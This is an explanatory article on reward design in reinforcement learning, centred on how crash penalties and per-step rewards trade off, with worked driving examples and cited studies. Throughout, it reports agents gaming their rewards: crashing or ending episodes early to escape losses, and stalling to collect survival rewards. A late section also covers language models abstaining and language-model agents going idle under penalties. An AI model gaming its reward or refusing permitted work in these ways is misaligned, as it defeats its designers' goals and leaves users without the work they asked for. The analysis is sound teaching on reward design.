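# How crash penalties and dense rewards interact in reinforcement learning, and how to correct their balance

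## What are crash penalties and dense rewards, and what does their ratio decide?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, computed by a rule that the task's designer writes. In tasks where things can break, such as driving, flying and walking, that rule often has two parts. Dense rewards are small amounts given at every or nearly every step, such as a positive reward for progress or a negative one for time taken. A crash penalty is a single large negative reward for entering a failure state, which ends the attempt.

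Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, a practice task in which the agent lands a small spacecraft on a pad, combines dense rewards with a crash penalty. The reward at each step rises as the lander nears the pad and slows down, and falls as it tilts or fires its engines (by 0.3 points for each frame in which the main engine fires). A crash brings −100. *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, part of the manual for the driving simulator MetaDrive, describes a reward function that adds weighted terms for the distance gained along the lane since the last step and the current speed as a fraction of 80 km/h, plus a termination reward given once, at the end.

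The effect of a crash penalty depends on its size relative to the dense reward the agent collects at each step. A penalty of −100 is much larger than the total reward from a good run worth 20 points, but only 1% of the total from a run worth 10,000. The useful ratio is the penalty's size divided by the typical reward per step, which gives the number of ordinary steps needed to offset one crash. This ratio determines how much risk of crashing is worth taking, so designers set that level of risk when they choose the two numbers, whether or not they intend to.

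### The basic terms

At each step, the agent observes the state, which describes its situation (such as its position, speed and distance to the car ahead), and takes an action, such as braking or steering left. It then receives a reward and observes a new state. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, and the agent learns by changing it. For each state, the policy gives either one action or a probability for each possible action.

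One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards in it. The agent's task is to maximise the return and not the next reward, so a good policy may take a loss now for a larger gain later. Where chance plays a part, the thing to maximise is the expected return, the average over many episodes. Many tasks also weight later rewards less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return becomes

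r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

and at γ = 0.99 a reward that comes fifty steps later counts for about 0.6 of its face value. The value function gives, for each state, the expected return from that state onwards under a particular policy. Rewards already in the bank do not enter into it.

When an episode terminates, the agent receives no further rewards or penalties. Theorists often represent what follows as an absorbing state, which the agent cannot leave and where every reward is zero, so the sum of rewards can continue forever without changing. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) uses this device to define the crash penalty exactly. It makes a set of failure states absorbing and subtracts a constant p from the ordinary reward when the system enters that set, so failure lowers the return by p once, discounted by the time taken to reach it. The paper also notes that practitioners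 usually set p by rule of thumb.

A crash incurs the penalty p and also ends the episode, so the agent gets none of the rewards it would have received afterwards. If those rewards would have been negative, avoiding them offsets the penalty by their total.

### What the designer wants and what the reward pays

A reward function expresses a designer's goals as numbers, and it can misstate them. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi et al., 2021) lists what matters in driving: progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. The agent learns only from the reward, so if the function leaves out passengers' experience, a policy that throws them about gets no lower reward for it.

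Designers also add shaping rewards, which are meant to guide learning rather than measure what the designers finally want. An agent that starts by steering at random may never reach its destination, so it can go a long time without learning anything from a reward for arriving, but it can learn at once from a small bonus for keeping near the centre of the lane. To tell shaping rewards from true ones, Knox and colleagues ask whether a term measures an outcome or encourages a particular method. Fuel cost is an outcome, and with a sensible weight it can be balanced against collisions without making a crash worth the fuel saved. A penalty for changing lanes encourages a method, and it discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Designers seldom observe this distinction. Of eight driving papers that the researchers studied closely and judged to contain shaping,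 none explicitly separated the shaping rewards from the true ones.

A reward for progress can be either shaping or a measurement of what the designer values, depending on the task. If a delivery firm cares only about parcels that arrive, half a journey is worth nothing to it, and a reward for each metre is shaping. A road-survey firm gains from each metre its vehicle covers, so for that firm the same reward is a measurement. The arithmetic below assumes that the progress reward measures real value. When half a journey is worthless to the designer, much of the trouble the arithmetic shows comes from rewarding partial journeys at all.

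### A 100-step drive

Consider a vehicle with a route of 100 steps. It earns 1 for each step of driving and 0 for each step parked. A crash costs C and ends the episode; otherwise the episode lasts 100 steps whatever the vehicle does. There is no discounting, which Knox and colleagues describe as the generally accepted way to specify a task that comes in episodes, although nearly all the papers they reviewed discount anyway because it helps deep networks to learn. Their comparison of three drives is also the origin of this example:

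- A vehicle that completes the route has a return of 100.
- A vehicle that drives for 50 steps and crashes on the fiftieth has a return of 50 − C.
- A vehicle that stays parked has a return of 0.

Nearly anyone would rank finishing first, parking second and crashing last. The returns match that order only if C exceeds 50, because parking returns 0 and crashing returns 50 − C. With a penalty of 10, crashing still returns 40, well above parking, even though the penalty looks large beside a reward of 1. Published reward functions contain the same mistake. Knox and colleagues were able to calculate the returns of a halfway crash and a parked car for nine of them, and the crash had the higher return in seven.

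The figure of 50 applies to a crash at the halfway point. A crash after k steps of driving gives a return of k − C, so a penalty of 60 ranks parking above a crash at step 50 but below a crash at step 80, which still returns 20. Only a penalty above 100 ranks parking above every possible crash on this route. If each step gives a reward of r instead of 1, parking ranks above a crash after k steps when C/r > k. The ratio C/r is therefore the number of steps of driving that one crash cancels. When crashes happen by chance, this ratio and the length of the route determine the break-even crash probability, at which driving and parking have equal expected returns.

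The example assumes that the vehicle decides only once, at the start, whether to set out. If it could see the obstacle coming and pull over at step 49, it would earn 49, which for any C above 1 is better than either crashing or staying parked. Real agents choose again at each step, so the comparison with parking matters most when the agent cannot stop midway or cannot tell in time that a crash is coming.

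Code may give a different sum. Here the vehicle receives its fiftieth unit of reward and the penalty on the same step. In Gymnasium's lander task, the −100 replaces the final step's reward, and MetaDrive likewise switches off its dense rewards at the end of the episode. Under that convention, the halfway crash returns 49 − C instead of 50 − C. One unit matters little, but the difference grows if a single step can give a large reward.

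### Rescaling and shifting the rewards

Only some reward adjustments change the best policy. Suppose C = 60, so that parking earns a higher return than crashing halfway, and a fallen tree blocks the road at step 50. The vehicle can't finish, so it must either set out and crash or stay parked.

| | As designed | Every reward doubled | Only the penalty halved | 1 subtracted at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
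| Complete the route (clear road) | 100 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Crash halfway | −10 | −20 | 20 | −60 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| Better choice on the blocked road | park | park | crash | crash |

Multiplying every reward and penalty by the same positive number does not change which policy is best. A return is a sum of rewards, so every return and every average of returns is multiplied by that number too, and the policies keep their ranking. Multiplying by −1 would reverse it. *CS234 Problem Session 2 Solutions*, from a Stanford course, uses this property to scale all values into the range from 0 to 1, multiplying rewards between 0 and R_max by (1 − γ)/R_max. Scaling can still affect how easily a learning algorithm finds the best policy, and practitioners do see deep networks learn better from rewards of moderate size.

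Halving only the penalty changes the balance, because a crash then cancels the reward from 30 steps of driving instead of 60. Doubling the reward for progress, perhaps to get a timid agent moving, has the same effect even if the penalty stays at 60, because what matters is the penalty's size relative to that reward.

The last column is the one most likely to surprise a designer. Subtracting 1 at every step is a common choice that should make the vehicle hurry. The completed route and the parked car both last 100 steps, so each loses 100 and the gap between them stays the same. The crash ends after 50 steps, so it loses only 50. The crash penalty needed to make parking better than crashing therefore rises from 50 to 100, and 60 is no longer enough. Adding 1 at every step would have the opposite effect. The crash would return 100 − C and parking would return 100, so any penalty would be enough.

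*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) explains when adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy. Adding a constant c changes an undiscounted return by c times the length of the episode. If all episodes from a given state have the same length, every return changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the same. If the agent can influence the length, the best policy may change. The paper's example is a maze with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal. Adding 2 to every reward makes it +1 per step, and the best policy is then to stay away from the goal for as long as possible.

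Adding a constant c to every reward preserves the best policy in discounted tasks that continue without end, because it adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every state under every policy. In a task that ends at a crash, the added value depends on how long the episode lasts, so the best policy can change. The standard reference on the subject, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), seems to contradict this. It says that positive linear transformations, which in utility theory include both rescaling and shifting, preserve the best policy, as do shaping rewards built from differences in a potential function. But *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, in restating the theorem, that the classical result concerns unending discounted tasks.

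The documentation of highway-env, another driving simulator, contradicts itself about shifting rewards within a single note. It justifies fitting all rewards between 0 and 1 by saying that shifting and scaling leave the optimal policy unchanged. It then forbids negative rewards because they may encourage the agent to end the episode early by causing a collision. The warning is right, and it is a counterexample to the justification, because if shifts were harmless here, negative rewards would work as well as positive ones.

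Adding a constant to the reward does harm because the constant no longer applies once the episode ends. The crashed episode can be treated as 100 steps long, with the last fifty spent in an absorbing state where every reward is zero. If the constant also applied to those fifty steps, it would change all three returns by the same 100 and do no harm. This matters even for designers who never choose a constant, such as those who fit a reward function to people's judgements about which of two short clips of behaviour is better. When the clips are equally long and a model scores each by its total reward, a constant adds the same amount to both, so the judgements cannot determine it. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes one solution, which is to include transitions from the absorbing state to itself, all with a reward of zero. This fixes zero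 as the reward after the episode ends, and the learned rewards are then set relative to it.

### Two meanings of "terminal cost"

Control engineers minimise costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. In control theory, "terminal cost" usually means the cost assigned to the state at the end of the planning horizon. Readers from reinforcement learning may take it to mean the penalty for a crash, because a crash terminates the episode.

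In control theory, a terminal cost is a planner's estimate of all the cost still to come after the last state it predicts. In model predictive control, the planner uses a model to predict the next N steps under various sequences of actions, where N is the planning horizon. It picks the sequence with the lowest total cost, carries out only the first action, and then plans again from the new state. The total includes the terminal cost because the world goes on after step N. The negative of the terminal cost, the end-of-horizon value, estimates the remaining return. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by the control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas, uses both a terminal cost at the end of a rolling horizon and a separate termination state that is absorbing and free of cost.

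On the 100-step drive, a planner at the start with a horizon of 10 steps predicts 10 units of reward. On a clear road, the correct end-of-horizon value is 90, so the terminal cost is −90, although nothing terminates at step 10. If there is a crash at step 50, the correct value is 40 − C and the terminal cost is C − 40. Because the crash is beyond the planner's horizon, its penalty can influence the first action only through the planner's estimate of the end-of-horizon value.

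*Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that sums seven cost terms for each predicted step, including a large fixed collision penalty. A separate terminal cost represents everything past the horizon. With a one-step horizon and the terminal cost set to zero, the simulated truck collided in 86 of 100 episodes, even though the collision penalty applied throughout. It kept its speed behind slower vehicles until braking carried a high cost. With the same horizon and a terminal cost that a neural network had learned from the same step costs, it had no collisions. It also had none when the horizon was extended to two steps with the terminal cost still at zero, so the size of the penalty had not been the problem.

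## Why would an agent choose to crash?

An agent avoids a crash only to the extent that crashing lowers its return. If the dense rewards are positive, the agent keeps everything it earned before the crash, so reckless behavior can earn more than careful behavior even after the penalty. If they are negative, a crash ends the episode and stops the losses, so the agent may gain by crashing as soon as it can. Either can lead an agent to prefer crashing over parking, a preference Knox and colleagues found in published driving rewards.

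### Progress that outweighs the penalty

Suppose the vehicle on the 100-step drive can choose between two roads. The side road is clear but allows only half speed, which earns 0.5 per step and 50 in all. The main road allows full speed, which earns 1 per step, but a fallen tree blocks it at step 80. If the vehicle cannot stop in time, the main road returns 80 − C. Whenever C is below 30, the best policy is to take the main road and hit the tree.

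An agent with this kind of reward drives too fast or brakes too late because the progress it makes that way is worth more than the crash penalty. It doesn't steer at obstacles, since the collision itself adds nothing to the return.

### A crash that stops the losses

In another version of this example, the agent receives a penalty of 1 per step instead of a reward for progress. The episode ends when the vehicle arrives or crashes, or after 500 steps. Completing the route returns −100, and a crash at step 5 returns −5 − C. The crash therefore has the higher return if the crash penalty C is below 95.

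That figure assumes an agent that can complete the route. An agent early in training may wander until the limit and lose 500, so crashing at step 5 is worse only if C exceeds 495. An agent that completes half its attempts and wanders through the others averages −300, so C must exceed 295 to make that crash worse. Raising the limit to 1,000 steps would raise the first of these thresholds to 995, even though the route, the vehicle and the harm done by a crash would be the same.

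Crashing is the better choice whenever the agent expects to lose more than the crash penalty, C, by continuing. This expected loss depends on the agent's current skill, so a penalty of 200 is ample for a trained driver but far too small for the same driver at the start of training.

*Reward Redesign*, a project page about training an automated car in simulated ring-road traffic, describes a reward that favored crashing. The reward was a sum of penalties for speed errors, spacing errors and use of the controls, so it could never rise above zero. It averaged about −0.5 per step, or −2,500 over an episode of 5,000 steps, while the collision penalty was 1. Crashing at step 100 therefore improved the agent's total reward by about 2,400. Discounting would not have changed this, since even at γ = 0.99 an endless per-step penalty of 0.5 adds up to 50, fifty times the collision penalty.

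The developers first suspected the safety mechanisms. The simulator's own collision avoidance had been overriding 99.1% of the agent's commands, so they switched it off and added an emergency brake with a lookahead of only a tenth of a second. The agent collided, and it kept colliding after they added a layer that limited unsafe acceleration. They then traced the crashes to the reward.

### The value of zero after termination

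Designers seldom choose the value of zero that follows termination, because the learning algorithm supplies it. *ReBound* (2026), a paper on agile driving, sets out how this happens in Q-learning, a method that estimates the return from each action in each state. The algorithm moves its estimate for the action just taken towards a target:

y = r + γ(1 − c) max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward for the step, and max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated return from the best action in the next state. The flag c is 1 if the step ended in a collision and 0 otherwise. On a collision, the second term is zero, so the target is r.

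Receiving zero reward after a crash can encourage or discourage crashing, depending on the rewards the agent would otherwise have received. If each of the 95 remaining steps would give a reward of −1, crashing without a penalty raises the agent's return by 95, but if each would give +1, crashing lowers it by 95. The per-step rewards can therefore create an incentive to crash or to avoid crashing even when the designer sets no crash penalty.

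The zero value assigned after a termination can act as a strong penalty by itself. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a human expert stops the agent when it goes wrong, and further training is meant to reduce the number of stops while keeping the policy close to what it had already learned. Treating each stop as a termination taught the policy to avoid stops, even though the reward for interventions was always zero. The policy avoided them even when that meant failing the task, and its success rate collapsed. The solution was to treat each stop as a truncation, which ends the episode but keeps the estimated value of the next state in the learning target.

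Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved that the sign of the rewards has the same effect on an idealised agent. They studied AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that can learn any computable environment, and a simpler version that knows its environment from the start. In these models, the probabilities of the possible next observations may add up to less than 1. They interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies and observes nothing more. They show that every policy then has the same value as if death were a permanent state with zero reward.

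An agent that knows its environment values an action that brings certain death at 0. If rewards are never negative and some other action has a nonzero value, that value must be positive, so the agent never takes the fatal action. If all rewards are negative, every action that might leave the agent alive is worth less than 0, so it takes a fatal action whenever one is available. Shifting rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore changes death from the worst outcome to the best.

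These theorems cover certain and immediate death. AIXI must learn how dangerous its environment is, but it observes only histories in which it survived. Martin and colleagues prove that its estimate of the risk on the path it follows tends to zero even when the danger is real. They also tentatively suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safety device, since an agent that became capable enough to threaten people would be capable enough to destroy itself first. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

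### When the agent learns its reward from demonstrations

Some agents learn by imitating an expert, using a learned reward instead of one written by a designer. The sign of that reward can be an unintended result of the formula used. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert and not from the agent. The agent's reward increases with D. One common formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative, and another, log D, is never positive. Both favour actions that resemble the expert's, but the first rewards the agent for every extra step, while the second penalises it.

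Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, tested the effect of the reward's sign alone. They fixed D at 0.5 for every action, so the reward was the same positive number at each step and carried no information about the expert. Trained on this reward, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper scored about 1,000 under the task's standard scoring, roughly a third of the expert's score. The standard scoring gives 1 point for each step the robot stays up, for at most 1,000 steps, so a robot that only kept its balance would score about the same.

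In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built two small test environments to detect the bias. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until a limit of ten steps, or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should keep the episode going, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should end the episode early. All the GAIL programs they tested learned from an optimal expert. Two of them matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, and a third did the reverse. The first two would have performed very well on a benchmark where the goal is to survive.

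Freire and colleagues also tested a method that learns from comparisons between clips of behaviour. Its performance on these tests ranged from random to expert, depending on the run. All the clips had the same length and total reward, so the comparisons contained no information and the method kept its random initial reward.

The reward's sign matters in larger tasks too. Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, compared eight reward formulas on simulated robots, with returns scaled so that good imitation scores about 1. On Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, where a fall or another failure ends the episode, the always-negative log D scored between −0.004 and 0.014, and the always-positive −log(1 − D) scored between 1.007 and 1.101. Both formulas worked well on HalfCheetah and Reacher. Episodes in the standard versions of those two tasks have a fixed length,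 so the agent cannot avoid negative rewards by ending them early. A positive reward was not always enough, however, since e^D, which is at least 1 at every step, failed on Ant. Wang suspects that it rewarded poor imitation too much early in training.

Kostrikov and colleagues correct the bias by learning a reward for the absorbing state instead of assuming that it is zero. They add a flag to the state that marks it as absorbing, and they extend both the expert's and the agent's episodes with a transition from the absorbing state to itself. The discriminator then gives that transition a reward like any other. If r(s_a) is the learned reward in the absorbing state, the return from the last real step becomes

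r(s_T, a_T) + γ r(s_a)/(1 − γ)

In a task where a simulated arm had to reach a block quickly, training with the formula −log(1 − D) and without this correction failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations. Discriminator-Actor-Critic learned the task quickly.

The same idea works for a reward written by hand. In the driving example with a penalty of 1 per step, the designer could continue the per-step penalty after a crash until step 500. A crash at step 5 would then return −500 − C, so completing the route would be better even if C were zero. Arrival must still end the per-step penalty. If arrival led to the same absorbing state as a crash, completing the route would also return −500, and the vehicle would have no reason to arrive.

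Discriminator-Actor-Critic uses one absorbing state for every ending. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, point out that if much of the expert's return comes from that state, an agent can collect most of that return by ending the episode without success. They tested the algorithm on three grid worlds where this was possible, including one where the agent had to reach a goal without touching lava. The algorithm settled on poor policies, and so did GAIL with log D. They used only three random seeds and their own variant of the algorithm, so their results support the claim less strongly than their argument does.

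Jena and colleagues recommend the reward log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. In Wang's comparison, this formula failed on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, just as log D did. A likely reason, which Kostrikov and colleagues had already given, is that the discriminator easily recognises the agent's actions early in training, so most of the rewards are negative and agents commonly learn to end the episode early.

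### Paying the agent to survive

A simpler remedy is an alive bonus, a fixed positive reward for each step on which the agent has not failed. The table compares two bonus sizes for the drive with a penalty of 1 per step.

| | No bonus | Bonus of 0.9 | Bonus of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the route in 100 steps | −100 | −10 | 100 |
| Wander until step 500 | −500 | −50 | 500 |
| Crash at step 5 | −5 − C | −0.5 − C | 5 − C |

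With a bonus of 2, each step is worth +1 overall, and a crash at step 5 is the worst outcome even without a penalty. But wandering now returns 400 more than arriving, because arriving ends the step rewards. The designer could add a reward for arriving, but it would have to exceed 400 and grow with the time limit. A bonus of 0.9 avoids this problem because each step is still worth −0.1, so arriving sooner is still better. The penalty needed to make a trained driver prefer the route to a crash falls from 95 to 9.5. For a beginner who wanders, it falls from 495 to 49.5.

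An agent can collect rewards for surviving without standing still. Jena and colleagues consider an agent that receives a fixed reward for each action the expert would have taken and nothing for any other action. It can follow the expert until one step before the goal and then alternate between right and wrong actions indefinitely. They show that this yields a higher return than finishing whenever the discount factor γ is above about 0.62, and most designers set γ close to 1.

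The developers of the ring-road car used a form of alive bonus. They calculated the largest possible penalty for one step, J_max, and replaced each step's penalty J with a reward of (J_max − J)/J_max. This equals a bonus of 1 per step minus the old penalty divided by J_max. A collision earns 0. *Reward Redesign* reports that the acceleration limits that had failed before worked with the new reward, but it gives no collision rates for comparison. The remedy suits a ring road because the car has no destination, so its whole task is to keep driving safely.

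Implementations differ in the reward they give on the final step. *SafeExplorer* (2026) notes that Ant still receives its bonus of 1 on the step that ends the episode. The reward for Go1, a four-legged robot, omits the bonus on that step and also has a floor of zero on every step. The floor matters more than the final bonus, because an agent can't increase its total reward by ending the episode if no step has a negative reward.

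### A robot arm that collided in every episode

In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to reach a goal beyond two pillars. Hao mainly studied the effect of an extra penalty for coming close to a pillar. In preliminary runs, a collision ended the episode, and the policy trained without the extra penalty collapsed to a 100% collision rate. Hao then changed the task so the arm could pass through the pillars, with a penalty of 0.2 for each step inside one.

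The published reward function shows whether crashing would have increased the agent's total reward. Each step subtracts the distance to the goal in metres plus a fixed penalty of 0.05, and adds any reduction in that distance. There is also a small penalty for jerky movement, and reaching the goal adds 5. A 5 cm step straight towards the goal adds 0.05, which only cancels the fixed penalty, so the distance penalty still makes the reward negative at every such step until the arm arrives.

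The paths learned without the extra penalty are 0.48 m long and include a detour, so 0.4 m is a reasonable estimate of the starting distance. The first return below is Hao's figure for a trained policy, and the others are undiscounted estimates.

| | Return |
|---|---|
| Reach the goal in about 10 steps | 3.27 |
| Head for the goal and hit a pillar on step 3, with a penalty of 0.2 | about −1.1 |
| Stay 0.4 m from the goal for all 100 steps | about −45 |

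Crashing would lose an arm more than 4 if it could reach the goal, but save it about 44 if it could not. If every attempt ended either at the goal or after 100 steps at that distance, crashing would be the better choice until the arm succeeded about 91% of the time. To deter an arm that never succeeded from crashing, the penalty would have to exceed 44, or about 28 with Hao's discount factor of 0.99.

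Hao does not report the size of the penalty in the preliminary runs. If it was also 0.2, the gain from ending the episode could explain the collapse. Hao later tried penalties of 5 and 10, but only in the version where the arm passes through the pillars, so those runs neither confirm nor rule out this explanation.

A failure of exploration could also explain the collapse. Hao placed the pillars so that at least one blocks the straight line from the start to any goal, and the policy does not observe their positions. An arm that heads straight for the goal will always collide. If the collision ends the episode, the arm never collects the 5 points that would make a detour worthwhile. Hao calls the collapse a failure to learn but did not isolate its cause. Repeating the preliminary runs with a terminal penalty of 50 would remove the gain from crashing. If the arm still collided in every episode,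 poor exploration would be the more likely cause.

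## Why would an agent refuse to act when the crash penalty is large?

A larger crash penalty weakens the incentive to crash, but it also lowers the expected return of every policy that might crash. The idle policy, which does nothing, has the same return whatever the penalty. If acting always carries some risk, a large enough penalty makes idling the best policy, and an agent that idles has found the optimum of its reward. Training can also produce an agent that idles when acting would earn more, but the arithmetic below assumes the agent estimates its crash risk accurately.

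### The break-even crash probability

Suppose the vehicle on the 100-step drive crashes halfway on a fraction p of its trips and completes the rest. Its expected return is

(1 − p) × 100 + p × (50 − C) = 100 − p(50 + C)

Parking returns 0, so driving and parking are equally good when

p = 100 / (50 + C)

This is the break-even crash probability, above which a vehicle should stay parked rather than drive.

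| Crash penalty C | Break-even crash probability | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40% | 2 trips in 5 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1 trip in 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1 trip in 10,000 |

Even with a penalty of 200 and a reward of 1 per step, a vehicle that crashes on 39% of its trips should set out. If the penalty is 1,000,000, a vehicle that crashes once in 9,000 trips should stay parked. Rearranging the formula gives the penalty needed to keep the vehicle parked whenever its crash risk exceeds p, which is C = 100/p − 50. A limit of 1% needs a penalty of 9,950, and a limit of one in a million needs about 100 million.

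The result is nearly the same for a vehicle that reconsiders at every step. If it can park at any time and its chance of crashing is the same at each step, driving another step is worthwhile as long as that chance is below 1/C. For C = 1,000, the limit is 0.1% per step, or about a 9.5% chance of crashing within 100 steps.

Knox and colleagues take the idea from utility theory. If someone prefers finishing to parking and parking to crashing, some gamble between finishing and crashing must be exactly as good as parking. They point out that people seem to make this comparison too, since drivers sometimes refuse to go out in severe weather.

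The same calculation applies to a language model that may decline to answer. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, study a scoring rule that gives 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If a model is right with probability q, its expected score from answering is q − λ(1 − q), which is positive only if q exceeds λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 4.5, it should answer only when it is more than 82% sure and otherwise abstain. Che and colleagues distinguish this optimal abstention from a training failure in which models also stopped answering questions they could still solve.

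### Fast, slow or parked

Most agents have more than two options. Suppose the vehicle can drive fast, earning 1 per step and crashing on 1% of trips, or drive slowly, earning 0.8 per step and crashing on 0.1%. Crashes again happen halfway, and parking still earns 0. The expected returns are:

- Fast: 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (50 − C) = 99.5 − 0.01C
- Slow: 0.999 × 80 + 0.001 × (40 − C) = 79.96 − 0.001C
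- Parked: 0

Fast and slow driving have equal expected returns when 19.54 = 0.009C, so C is about 2,171. Slow driving and parking have equal expected returns when 79.96 = 0.001C, so C is 79,960.

| Crash penalty C | Fast | Slow | Parked | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 89.5 | 79.0 | 0 | fast |
| 10,000 | −0.5 | 70.0 | 0 | slow |
| 100,000 | −900.5 | −20.0 | 0 | parked |

A designer who wants careful driving must therefore keep the penalty between about 2,171 and 79,960. With a smaller penalty, the vehicle takes ten times the risk for a quarter more reward. With a larger one, it never leaves, because every driving option carries some risk.

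Slow driving is the best choice over a wide range of penalties because it gives up little reward for a large gain in safety. If slow driving earned less than about 0.1 per step, no penalty would make it the best choice. Fast driving would be best up to a penalty of 9,950 and parking after that, so a designer raising the penalty would see the vehicle switch directly from driving fast to parking.

Each switching point is the difference in expected dense reward divided by the difference in crash probability. The penalty therefore determines how much dense reward the agent will give up to lower its chance of crashing. At C = 10,000, it will give up one unit of reward to lower that chance by 0.01 percentage points.

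*BXRL* (2026) describes an agent that learned to drive on a simulated highway. The agent first learned to slow down and keep to the right-hand lane, which raised its survival rate from 0.04 to 0.85 over four million steps. It then learned to speed up and collided more often, because the extra reward for speed outweighed the penalties.

A test on a skidding car gives weaker evidence of the opposite error. The controller in *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) succeeded in 81.8% of trials with its standard weights. Raising the safety weight lowered the success rate, and so did cutting the progress weight. Both changes make safety count for more relative to progress, and the researchers suspected that too large a safety penalty had made the policy overly conservative. But changing the stability weight in either direction also hurt performance, so the standard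 weights may simply have been well tuned.

### What the agent optimises when the penalty dominates

Let G be a policy's expected dense reward and p its crash probability, so that its expected return is G − pC. Dividing every return by C does not change the ranking, and gives

G/C − p

As the crash penalty C grows, G/C shrinks towards zero, and the only difference that matters between policies is p, the probability of crashing. The agent therefore minimises p, and the task matters only when choosing between policies that are equally likely to crash.

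*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this for tasks that end in either a safe state or an unsafe one. Beyond a certain penalty, the optimal policy minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state, whatever the task's other rewards are. That penalty is the range of the step rewards multiplied by the longest expected episode, then divided by the smallest difference in safety between any two policies. For the three-option drive, it is 1 × 100 / 0.001, or 100,000. The paper presents it as an exact limit, but it is too high in this example, where parking is already best from 79,960. Because the formula divides by the difference in safety, the closer two policies are in crash probability, the larger the penalty must be before the agent always takes the safer one.

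An agent that minimises its chance of crashing can still learn to act. Nangue Tasse and colleagues rule out idling by assuming that the return of a policy that never finishes falls without limit. When they trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among hazards, a penalty estimated by their method greatly reduced its failures, and it still learned to complete the task. However, it earned less reward than robots trained by other methods, and the researchers acknowledge that their policies were very risk-averse.

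Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, exclude idling in another way, by penalising every failure to reach the goal, including giving up. They prove that, above some finite penalty, the optimal policies are those that maximise the chance of success first and minimise cost second, as if the penalty were infinite. In one of their examples, an agent can reach the goal for certain at a cost of 3, or incur a cost of 1 for a 50% chance. The two options are equally good when the failure penalty is 4, and the certain route is better when the penalty is higher.

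Whether a dominant penalty produces a careful agent or an idle one depends on which failures it covers. In the three-option drive, if parking were penalized as heavily as a crash, it would return −C, and slow driving would be best at every penalty above 2,171. But few designers think parking is as bad as crashing.

In the extreme case, the agent has nothing to gain from the task. G is then zero for every policy, acting returns −pC, and any penalty makes idling the best choice. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, call this the inaction trap. When they trained language-model agents with penalties for forbidden actions and no reward for completing the task, success fell to zero in every run.

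Penalties did not stop agents from acting when Li and Shi kept the reward for success and added credit for following the rules. On a benchmark of tasks carried out through shell commands, harmful actions fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, while productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13. The agents completed few tasks with or without the penalty (about 10% and 12%, respectively), so the benchmark could hardly have shown a loss of ability. But the rise in productive actions shows that the agents did not become safer by doing less. They could avoid destructive commands and keep working, whereas the vehicle on the three-option drive has no safe way to keep driving.

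### When is a very large penalty right?

Some failures can't sensibly be given a finite penalty. Kolobov and colleagues compare a traveller who may miss a concert with a team climbing Everest. Missing the concert wastes only the price of the ticket, so the traveller should take a cheap flight with a risky connection instead of hiring a jet. A climber may treat death as infinitely bad, in which case no saving in time or money can justify extra danger. But a climber who accepts no risk at all would stay at home. The safest ascent is the best choice in this example only because the theory counts never reaching the summit as a failure.

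A very large penalty also protects against mistakes elsewhere in the reward. If a designer has made the reward for progress too generous, a moderate penalty may no longer deter crashes, while a huge one still will. The designer also doesn't need to recalculate it for each new task. When a useful policy with no risk exists, this protection has no drawback. If slow driving never crashed, its return would be 80 at any penalty, and parking would never be better. Massiani and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for systems without randomness that start in a state where failure is avoidable.

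A designer may find out from a collision that the penalty is too small, but a penalty that is too large is easy to notice because the vehicle usually does not move. Published driving rewards tend to penalize crashes too little. For nine of them, Knox and colleagues calculated how far a car would have to drive per collision for driving and parking to score the same. Under all nine, driving would score higher than parking even for a car that crashed more often than they roughly estimated drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers do.

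The argument against a large crash penalty is that real vehicles carry some risk of crashing even after every precaution, so a penalty that ignores this risk effectively trains the agent not to drive. It also makes the agent give up far too much reward for tiny gains in safety. At C = 1,000,000, reducing the crash probability by 0.01 percentage points is worth 100, the reward for the entire route. An error of the same size in the agent's estimate of the risk would be enough to reverse its decision.

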